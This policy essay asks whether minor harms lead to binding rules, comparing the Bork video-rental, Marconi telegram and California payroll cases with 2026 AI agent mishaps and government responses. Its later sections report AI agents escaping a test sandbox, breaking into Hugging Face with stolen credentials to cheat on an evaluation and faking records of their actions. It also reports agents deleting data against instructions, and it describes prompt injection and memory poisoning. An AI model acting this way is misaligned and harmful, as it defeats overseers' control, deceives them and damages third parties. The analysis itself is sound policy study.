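President Ronald Reagan nominated Robert Bork to the Supreme Court in July 1987. Bork had argued that the Constitution contains no general right to privacy, which prompted Michael Dolan, a reporter for Washington's *City Paper*, to ask for the family's rental history at the judge's local video store. An employee handed it over. Dolan's article appeared on September 25, while the Senate was still considering the nomination, and revealed a liking for Hitchcock and the Marx Brothers.

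Congress responded to the disclosure with a law, although the store could have called it an employee's indiscretion and told its staff not to repeat it. Senator Patrick Leahy, who later voted against Bork, denounced the disclosure during the confirmation hearings, and members of both parties took up the cause. Reagan signed the Video Privacy Protection Act on November 5, 1988. With a few exceptions, it forbids rental businesses to disclose which films an identifiable customer has rented unless the customer consents, and it lets customers sue for at least $2,500.

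Two other factors helped besides the description. Congress had protected the viewing records of cable subscribers in 1984, so legislators had a model to copy. They also rented videos themselves and could easily imagine a reporter asking for their rental records.

Library records provide a rough control. The Senate bill at first protected them as well, and the argument for keeping a person's reading private is at least as strong as the one for films. But the Judiciary Committee removed library records from the bill because, according to its 1988 report, it could not resolve how the protection would apply to law enforcement. The description was the same and the potential harm was similar, but library records faced an objection that video records had not, and they got no federal protection.

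### The prince's telegram

In March 1902, Prince Heinrich of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, was sailing home from a tour of the United States. He reportedly tried to radio his thanks to President Theodore Roosevelt, but operators from Guglielmo Marconi's company refused to handle the message because the ship carried a rival German system. Later accounts differ on the details, so the incident is less certain than what followed.

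The refusal was company policy. Marconi's company supplied ships with both equipment and operators, and it barred the operators from exchanging routine messages with ships that used another maker's sets. A shipping line that wanted to reach Marconi's many shore stations therefore had to become a Marconi customer. The company more or less described this as a commercial dispute between suppliers, since it had built the stations at its own expense. The German government treated it as a monopoly over a means of communication that every seafaring nation needed.

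Nine countries met in Berlin in August 1903. Most of them agreed that shore stations should accept messages from any ship regardless of its equipment, but Britain and Italy, which had agreements with Marconi, did not. A larger conference in 1906 adopted the first International Radiotelegraph Convention, which made this requirement binding from July 1908.

Germany would most likely have called a radio conference sooner or later, even without the prince's telegram. It had radio manufacturers to protect, and in 1903 the emperor pressed the two main ones to merge as Telefunken. Its navy did not want to depend on a British firm. European states had also been regulating telegraphy together since 1865, so their diplomats knew how to draft such an agreement. The International Telecommunication Union's published history presents the 1903 conference as a result of the telegram, which probably gives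 the telegram too much credit. The telegram may have determined the timing, and it supplied a story that was easy to repeat.

### The payroll breach

On April 5, 2002, an intruder broke into a computer at the Teale Data Center, which served the California state government. The computer held payroll records for state employees, including the governor and all 120 members of the legislature. Staff discovered the intrusion on May 7, and the employees heard about it later that month.

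Legislators focused on the delay, which the data center could not make up for by securing the computer and announcing the fix, as a software company would. People whose Social Security numbers may be in a stranger's hands need to know quickly so they can watch for fraudulent loans. Governor Gray Davis signed the resulting law, SB 1386, in September. It requires businesses and state agencies to tell Californians when an unauthorized person has acquired certain unencrypted personal data. It was the first such law in the country, and by 2018 every other state had one.

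This is the most useful of the three cases for understanding agent mishaps because it shows how an account of a harm can still hold after a truthful report that the fault is fixed. The account has to describe a problem that the repair doesn't address. For example, Railway's repair after the PocketOS deletion gave drivers no way to learn why their bookings had vanished.

Again, factors other than the description contributed. The legislature's findings in SB 1386 cite the 1,932 identity theft cases that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department received in 2000, more than twice as many as the year before. Joe Simitian, the assemblymember who carried the companion bill, had already put a notification duty into an earlier privacy bill. He later recalled in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* how much it helped that his colleagues were themselves in the payroll database.

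### Why successful cases overstate the odds

These three cases are well known because a rule followed. Anyone who works backward from existing laws will find a small incident behind some of them, whether one small harm in ten leads to a law or one in ten thousand. The cases therefore show that a small harm *can* produce a binding rule, which refutes the strictest version of the small-harm explanation, but they don't show how often this happens.

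Cases that produced no rules are harder to find, though some are on record. In January 2000 an extortionist claimed to have stolen about 300,000 credit card numbers from CD Universe, an online music store, and published thousands of them. The press covered it widely, and everybody called it a security breach. It was arguably worse than the California intrusion, since the thief actually exposed the data, but no state passed a notification law in response.

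Retelling successful cases also makes the incident look more important than it was. People remember a prince's snubbed telegram more easily than a dispute about industrial policy. Lawmakers have a similar reason to tie a bill to a vivid event, as Phil Ting did with California's robotaxi law.

At a 2026 conference panel on which AI shocks might lead to regulation, Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo argued that the biggest event does not always drive new rules. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that he attributed this to timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine. His explanation is compatible with all three historical cases, but it omits their most obvious similarity, which is that the victims were prominent or powerful: a nominee to the Supreme Court, an emperor's brother and an entire state legislature.

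This is a serious problem for the framing explanation, because powerful victims can both choose how a harm is publicly described and get officials to act on it. If senators called the Bork disclosure an invasion of privacy because they feared for their own records, that fear could explain both the description and the statute. In the earlier calculation, which used invented probabilities, one small harm that was described in alarming terms and followed by a rule shifted the odds tenfold toward the framing view. Each of these three cases should shift them far less, because such victims would have been fairly likely to get a rule even if the description had made no difference.

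The victims of agent mishaps have so far had much less influence: a photographer, the founders of small companies and people waiting for rental cars. Summer Yue works for a powerful company but holds no public office. An agent that erased the case files of a few dozen members of Congress would be more comparable to the payroll breach, even if it did no more damage than Replit's agent did.

### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

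AI agents drew some official responses in the first half of 2026, and the strongest were in China. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that had deleted Yue's emails, had become a craze there. Chinese users called running it "raising lobsters", after the red lobster in its logo, and large cloud companies offered one-click installation.

In early March, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, which carries a Bloomberg report, relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the notices, who said they varied in strictness. Some barred employees from installing the program even on personal phones that used the company's network, and one person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices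 only required prior approval. Several recipients had to report existing installations so that their superiors could check and possibly remove them.

These notices belong at the third level of official response, restrictions on government use, although they also cover state-owned banks, which are only loosely part of government. Private companies and individuals could still use OpenClaw. Shenzhen's Longgang district was even consulting on subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for developing OpenClaw applications, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

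It is harder to establish whether accidental deletions contributed to the restrictions. The people who described the notices gave only "security" as the reason, and the authorities did not publish the texts. Chinese agencies' public warnings are more specific, and they don't all cover the same risks.

The National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team (CNCERT) issued an alert on March 10. According to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, the alert covered four risks. Attackers could hide instructions in web pages to make the agent leak keys, a technique called *prompt injection*. The agent could misunderstand its user and delete critical data, "including emails or core production information". Some plugins contained malicious code. OpenClaw also had known vulnerabilities that could let an attacker take over a system. Accidental deletion, which CNCERT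 called "misoperation", is the only one of the four risks that needs no attacker.

Accidental deletion was not the main concern, though. China Daily (2026) led its report on the same alert with OpenClaw's "extremely fragile" default security settings, and The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity site, led with the danger that attackers could seize control of a user's computer. A separate alert from China's industry ministry, as CGTN summarizes it, covered only cyberattacks and data leaks. The ministry's vulnerability database then published guidance warning that connecting OpenClaw to messaging apps could give it excessive permission to read, write and delete files. Such permission could lead to harm whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker was sending it instructions.

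CNCERT's warning about deletion also reached smaller institutions. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a notice to its users on running OpenClaw safely, lists "hallucination and misoperation" among five risks. It adds that the problem is especially noticeable with small or outdated models, which reads more like advice about an unreliable tool than a warning about intruders.

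The mishaps came early enough that they could have had some influence on the CNCERT alert. The OECD's incident monitor dates its entry on Yue's inbox, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), to February 23, 15 days before the alert. A second entry, *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), dated February 28, combines reports of deleted emails and hard-drive data with a vulnerability called ClawJacked that could let malicious websites hijack an agent. Anyone at CNCERT following news about OpenClaw would have come across the deletions and the security flaws at about the same time. CNCERT's example of emails fits Yue's case well, but email is also one of the most common uses of OpenClaw.

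China had enough reasons to restrict OpenClaw even if it had never deleted an email. The program needs broad access to private data and can send it elsewhere, so a state bank that feared leaks to foreign actors would have removed it anyway. The Star connects the notices to President Xi Jinping's treatment of data as a matter of national security and to the Communist Party's concern about losing control over an important technology.

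China's restrictions are limited evidence about the effect of framing. A clean test would change only how an accidental deletion was described, but China's agencies were responding to real security flaws and listed accidental deletion alongside them. Officials did treat a mishap as a security matter, but it is impossible to tell whether they would have restricted the program over that risk alone.

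### From notices to national guidelines

On May 8, three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents in general. The official reasons this time were closer to how one would describe an agent mishap. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official from the agency named three risks that come from agents' autonomy and extensive permissions: privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and "behavioral loss-of-control". An agent that deletes a database against its instructions is a fair example of an unauthorized action and arguably of loss of control.

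The guidelines, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, call for a clear division between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorization and decisions an agent may make alone. Users are to keep the final say, and agents are not to exceed their authorization. For everyday entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely mostly on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. In sensitive sectors, the authorities are to decide where agents may be used and to impose measures such as registration, testing and product recalls.

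These provisions are the closest thing to new binding law that followed the mishaps. But the guidelines direct regulators to create requirements for sensitive sectors and impose none on companies themselves, so they count as guidance until a regulator acts on them. Even then, a coding agent at a firm like PocketOS or an email assistant like Yue's would probably fall into the lightly regulated group.

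The same official also described the guidelines as a way of carrying out the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which predates most of the mishaps and aims for more than 70 percent adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidelines promote 19 areas of use. A government planning to put agents into hospitals and power grids would need rules about authorization even if none of the mishaps had happened.

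Later Chinese measures stayed voluntary. In September the government issued a third version of its AI safety governance framework, which covers agents, judging by the title of China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In November, a government research institute led 20 organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, in adopting a "self-discipline convention" on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, several of which have little to do with preventing harm, such as compatibility between products and faster use of agents in manufacturing.

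### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government published guidance on agents before OpenClaw became popular. Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched the framework at Davos on January 22, 2026. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sorts the harms agents can do into five types. Under "disruption to connected systems", it gives the example of an agent "deleting a production codebase".

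IMDA also tells organizations to consider how easily an agent's actions can be reversed before deciding where to use it. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions, and its first example is the permanent deletion of data. It recommends the same approval before an agent does anything outside its usual scope, such as opening a database it does not need for its work. The PocketOS agent took both kinds of action three months later.

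Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, although organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework therefore belongs at the second level of official response.

IMDA does not tie its example to an incident, so any link to a mishap is an inference. The Replit deletion had made headlines six months earlier, and Business Insider's headline said "code base", although Lemkin had lost a database. The resemblance makes Replit a plausible source for the example, but a poor explanation for the framework as a whole. Singapore had published a general AI governance framework in 2020 and was extending it to each new kind of system. The launch statement from the ministry, MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), refers to "potential new risks",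 including unauthorized or erroneous actions, which suggests that the government was preparing for these risks.

The May revision could draw on more experience. IMDA reports that more than 60 companies had commented on the first version. One of them, Dayos, which automates office software, had sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles about 60 percent of the requests alone, including password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30 percent and does not touch the rest, which includes changes to live systems.

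IMDA also published guidance on OpenClaw itself in its *Case Study* (2026), dated May 14. The five main concerns are immature software, weak access controls, exposure of sensitive data, malicious add-ons and *memory poisoning*, in which an attacker plants instructions in the agent's stored notes. Accidental deletion appears in the practical advice rather than among these concerns. The guidance says organizations should require approval before the agent deletes critical data, and should test this by asking it to "clean up the folder" and checking that it stops, shows a preview and waits.

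The case study advises enforcing such approvals through the system rather than through written instructions, which the agent may bypass or "forget". Yue's agent had forgotten her instruction to confirm before acting. IMDA does not mention her, and by May the weakness was widely known among people who worked with agents. Two weeks later, Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, repeated the advice on deletion in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). In Singapore, as in China, advice about an agent's own mistakes reached the public in documents mainly about attackers.

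### The NIST request and the answers to it

The American request for information of January 8, 2026, went further than either of these in treating agents' mistakes as a security problem. CAISI, the NIST center that issued it, listed harm from uncompromised models as the third category of new risk, after attacks and deliberate backdoors. It asked respondents with little time to prioritize certain questions, including one about undoing an agent's actions.

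A request for information does not commit the government to anything, so it ranks slightly below voluntary guidance. It is still useful evidence because it gave companies and researchers an official opportunity to describe accidental harm as a security threat, and their answers are public.

In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a group of Princeton researchers predicted that most respondents would write about attacks and backdoors, and they devoted their answer to CAISI's third category. CAISI's examples for that category were models that pursue the wrong objective or exploit loopholes in how their task is specified. The researchers argued that an agent can be dangerous without being misaligned, because it may behave differently each time it runs.

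They based this on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using over 500 benchmark runs and 12 measures of reliability. Agents often produced different results when repeating a task under identical conditions, and small changes in wording could make them fail. Between early 2024 and late 2025, new models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. The researchers gave deleting a production database as an example of a catastrophic failure, and pointed out that ordinary accuracy scores count such a failure the same as a badly formatted answer.

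The researchers drew a comparison with aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat a malfunction as a safety matter whether or not anybody caused it on purpose. They recommended an anonymous system for reporting agent failures, modeled on aviation's. This well-developed alternative to the fixable-bug account presents deletions as signs of industry-wide unreliability that no single patch will fix, and it gives a public body something to do. However, the researchers proposed standard tests, guidance and shared reporting, and did not ask for a binding rule.

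Few others emphasized that. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 substantive responses and found wide agreement that prompt injection was the greatest threat. The most common recommendation was to extend NIST's existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Trade associations wanted guidance to stay voluntary and flexible. The Princeton group's prediction was right, and the preference for voluntary measures was strong even in a discussion that used the word "security" throughout.

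According to the review, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that current federal definitions of a security incident don't fit harm caused by an *authorized* agent. The PocketOS agent used a valid token, so calling the deletion a breach is at best debatable under a definition that depends on unauthorized access. Both companies thus pointed to a gap that left such events uncounted, which complicates the idea that developers always preferred to present agent failures as bugs. However, they were discussing definitions for voluntary guidance and for federal agencies' own systems, where wider reporting would place little burden on them.

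Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary guidance may still matter because courts may use a NIST standard to judge whether a company was negligent, agencies may write it into purchasing contracts, and insurers may make it a condition of coverage. If that happens, a company that lets agents delete live data without confirmation could eventually be held liable or lose contracts or insurance coverage, even though no legislature has prohibited the practice. The scale of official response rates guidance as it was first issued, so it would miss these later effects.

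### Did the mishaps cause any of these measures?

All of these measures came after at least one mishap. Showing that a mishap caused a measure would require further evidence, such as an official citing the mishap, a draft that changed soon afterward, or a provision so specific that it is hard to explain otherwise. The table uses the mishaps that were public by each date.

| Measure | Level of official response | Does it cover accidental deletion? | Mishaps already public | Sign of a causal link |
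|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST request, January 8, 2026 | Below voluntary guidance | In general terms, including undoing an agent's actions | Replit, Antigravity | None |
| Singapore's framework, January 22 | Voluntary guidance | Yes, with a deleted codebase as an example | Replit, Antigravity | The example resembles Replit |
| China's notices to state bodies and banks, early March | Restriction on government use | Unknown | Also the OpenClaw inbox | None |
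| CNCERT's alert, March 10 | Voluntary guidance | Yes, as one of four risks | Also the OpenClaw inbox | It mentions deleted emails soon after the inbox deletion |
| China's guidelines on agents, May 8 | Guidance that tells regulators to set requirements | Indirectly, as unauthorized action and loss of control | Also PocketOS | None |
| Singapore's OpenClaw case study, May 14 | Voluntary guidance | Yes, as an action that needs approval | Also PocketOS | Its warning about "forgotten" instructions fits the inbox deletion |

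The signs of a causal link are limited to individual examples and sentences in the published documents. Somebody at IMDA or CNCERT quite likely had a real deletion in mind when choosing an example, but it is much less likely that either organization would have published nothing without it. NIST was also working on agent security before the first of the six mishaps. Its request refers to a January 2025 technical post on how attackers hijack agents.

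The levels in the table fit the small-harm explanation fairly well. That explanation allows for guidance, and possibly restrictions on government use, after a minor loss. No measure in the table is stronger than that, even though officials in all three countries had stopped treating accidental deletion as merely a developer's bug. If the view that such mishaps are fixable bugs had been the main obstacle, stronger measures should have been easier to find in these documents, where that view is absent.

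A defender of the framing explanation can reply that officials only half adopted the new description. They classed deletion as a security risk, but they usually placed it after prompt injection and malicious plugins, and their advice was mostly for users: restrict permissions, require approval and keep logs. Developers recommended similar steps after their own mishaps. By leaving it mostly to users to act, officials kept the part of the fixable-bug account that matters most for regulation.

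The differences between the countries are easier to explain by what each government was able and willing to do. Chinese authorities can send a notice to a state-owned bank and expect it to comply within days. CAISI can only advise, and Singapore chose guidance under a policy of leaving room for innovation. This favors the political-conditions explanation, but only tentatively, because the three governments were responding to different things. China was dealing with one foreign program spreading through its banks, while Singapore and the United States were preparing advice about agents in general.

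## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The intrusion isn't an agent mishap, but it comes closer than most of the mishaps to combining little harm with a serious description, which can separate the framing explanation from the small-harm explanation. The agents apparently destroyed nothing, and OpenAI publicly called the event "unprecedented".

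### What the agents did and what it cost

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the company had relaxed the models' usual refusals for the test and ran it in an environment with no direct internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, used it to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then entered Hugging Face's systems, partly with stolen credentials, to cheat on the test.

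*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to July 9–13. Later investigations showed that it was bigger than OpenAI's first account suggested. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, summarized their findings in a September 2 letter to the company. About 1,200 agents coordinated through an improvised message board, about 700 of them joined the attack, and investigators found agents faking records of what they had done. OpenAI's own security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the company let the tests continue.

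The material damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company later said five customer datasets were involved, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, but has not published the cost. The agents also got into four accounts on other services. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Forlini, said that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

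PocketOS arguably suffered more, because its outage disrupted rental firms and drivers, while no one has reported that Hugging Face lost any data. However, a backup can restore a deleted booking but can't make a copied dataset secret again. The intrusion also revealed more about future harm, which counts under Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. Agents that could enter a technology company's systems without being asked might also have entered a hospital's.

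### An alarming label and a familiar remedy

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose models the system used. OpenAI identified them as its own on July 21. Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI realized this only after Hugging Face's post. OpenAI therefore could not have been the first to describe the event, and by then a description like "test environment fault" would have looked evasive.

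OpenAI called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident," but the rest of its post was closer to an ordinary postmortem. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal and listed repairs: tighter infrastructure controls, a patch for the flawed software, better monitoring and an outside review. Despite the alarming label, OpenAI presented itself as the one who would fix the problem.

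The headline of Combs (2026), *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, indicates that people immediately disagreed about whether the label was too strong or too weak. In *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) called this sort of statement both "an alarming admission and a subtle brag", since a model that can hack a company is also a powerful product. They quote Jake Williams, a security researcher who suspected a plain control failure in OpenAI's lab and dismissed talk of a "highly isolated" system as an excuse or marketing. An alarming description can therefore benefit the developer, which the simple version of the framing explanation doesn't allow for.

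*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published on September 21 by the UN-convened Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives the clearest statement of the two readings. Under what the panel's 40 experts called the "default interpretation," OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. They were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better network controls would address the security lapses but not the problems that come from training.

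People who agreed that the event was alarming drew different lessons from it. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face called for more regulation, according to Kahn and Forlini. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted unrestricted open models, because Anthropic's models had refused to do much of the analysis of the attack and his staff had turned to a Chinese model. A German minister responded by urging the country to become self-sufficient in AI faster, according to Reuters' *German minister urges faster AI self-sufficiency after OpenAI test breach* (2026).

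### The response, by date and level

| Date in 2026 | Response | Level of official response |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Public attention; a bill is not yet a rule |
| July 31 | Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing | Public attention |
| August 10 | 29 House Democrats send OpenAI 23 questions | Public attention |
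| August | A coalition of state attorneys general demands transparency | Public attention, from offices that can sue |
| September 15 | A letter from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asking for a vote becomes public | Public attention |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary commitments, comparable to voluntary guidance |
| September 30 | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | Enforcement of existing law |
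| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Enforcement of existing law |
| December 3 | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord | Voluntary commitments |

The first bill appeared two days after OpenAI's post. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without a kill switch would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order up to $20 million a day. The sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, probably already had a draft ready, since they could hardly have written all this in two days. The bill was also an imperfect match for the event, because a kill switch is of little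 use to a company that doesn't know its agents have escaped.

In their letters, House members treated the intrusion as more than a fault that OpenAI was repairing. In the bipartisan letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), members expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time, and raised Delangue's point that safety guardrails had hampered the defenders. Casar and 28 colleagues went further in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), writing "These are no ordinary cybersecurity incidents" and calling for hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails. OpenAI replied on August 31, but Casar called the answer "insufficient" because the company had not released its logs or counted how often its models had reached the internet without permission.

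The state attorneys general also asked for transparency. A statement from the Pennsylvania attorney general's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, gives the coalition's view that OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly. It also wrongly says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. One of the two models OpenAI named was an internal prototype that it never planned to release.

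### Why Congress did not act before the election

Congressional interest rose again in September, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that several new bipartisan efforts followed within a week and that the warnings revived older bills. One was a 2025 bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would set up a federal program to test advanced AI systems. In their letter to congressional leaders, they argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do.

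House Speaker Mike Johnson disagreed that Congress had to act. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the AI companies on September 15, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would end after the November elections, and Johnson had signaled that it would do nothing on AI before then. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at a policy lunch that day.

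Senators were no closer to a vote. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. But he said that passing an AI bill before the elections "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By September 29 those talks had stalled, and both senators had ruled out committee action before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

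President Trump's position changed several times. On September 14, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Fifteen days later, he hosted the companies at the White House and published an accord with six of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" in the accord's title is Trump's preferred word for AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering giving the accord legal force.

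In early October, Trump announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Over two months, he went from denying the danger to accepting voluntary safeguards, but he did not support a binding law.

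### California's lawsuit

The strongest response came from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. He used two existing laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public-nuisance provisions cover interference with rights that a community shares. Neither requires deaths or a billion dollars in damage, which the state's frontier AI law requires for most incidents.

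The complaint's account of the event differs from OpenAI's. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds the allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and deceived the public about its safety practices. In Deborah Stone's terms, Bonta replaced a mechanical story, in which a model pursued its goal too hard, with one a court can act on, in which a company knew the risk and took it.

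Xinhua reports another allegation, that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Such a gap in disclosure would matter even if OpenAI had fixed every fault, much as the delay in telling state employees about the California payroll breach mattered.

The lawsuit seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more to a company of its size than the money.

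OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also listed the steps OpenAI had taken since July, including stronger safeguards and published reports. This list presents the problem as a fixable bug, but that account did not stop Bonta from acting. Pusateri's first point weakens the account, because it presents the problem as industry-wide.

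### What had become law by December

No new binding law had followed from the intrusion by early December 2026, but the White House had got the six companies to set dates for voluntary pledges. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, and have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31. The auditors' work has no deadline.

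Congress had stronger proposals than in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That clause closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion and, depending on its wording, might also cover a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

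The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Londono (2026) observes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many new members want strict AI rules but any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. By December, fewer than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, whereas the law protecting video rental records took 13 months to pass after a newspaper published Robert Bork's. The lack of a law by December is therefore weak evidence that none will come.

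### Diplomacy without a complaint

Governments discussed the intrusion at the United Nations, but there is no public record of one government formally complaining to another about it. In late September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Security Council. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, called on the council floor for the most advanced AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). The United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Both countries had taken similar positions before July.

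OpenAI told UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, about activity that had targeted the agency's system more than 16,000 times, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). UNCTAD responded by calling for mandatory reporting, but an agency can't conclude a treaty. Foreign ministries also had little to protest about, because the main victim was an American company attacked by another American company's agents. Hugging Face's founders are French, but the company is American.

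### The test incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Models from developers other than OpenAI also attacked real systems during tests. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four such incidents. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar intrusion. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google confirmed its models had entered three companies' systems.

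"Misconfiguration" is a plainer word than "unprecedented", and these incidents seem to have drawn a much weaker official reaction. No state is known to have sued over them, and OpenAI's complaint about being singled out also suggests the reaction was weaker. This appears to fit the framing explanation.

However, these incidents differed from OpenAI's in three other ways, any of which could explain the milder reaction regardless of the wording. They came to light later, when the idea of an agent escaping from a test was no longer new. They were also apparently smaller, since no other developer reported hundreds of agents working together for days. Finally, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, whereas investigators found OpenAI's agents faking records.

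Anthropic, too, described more than a fixable bug. It reported a misconfiguration, but it also judged the models' behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

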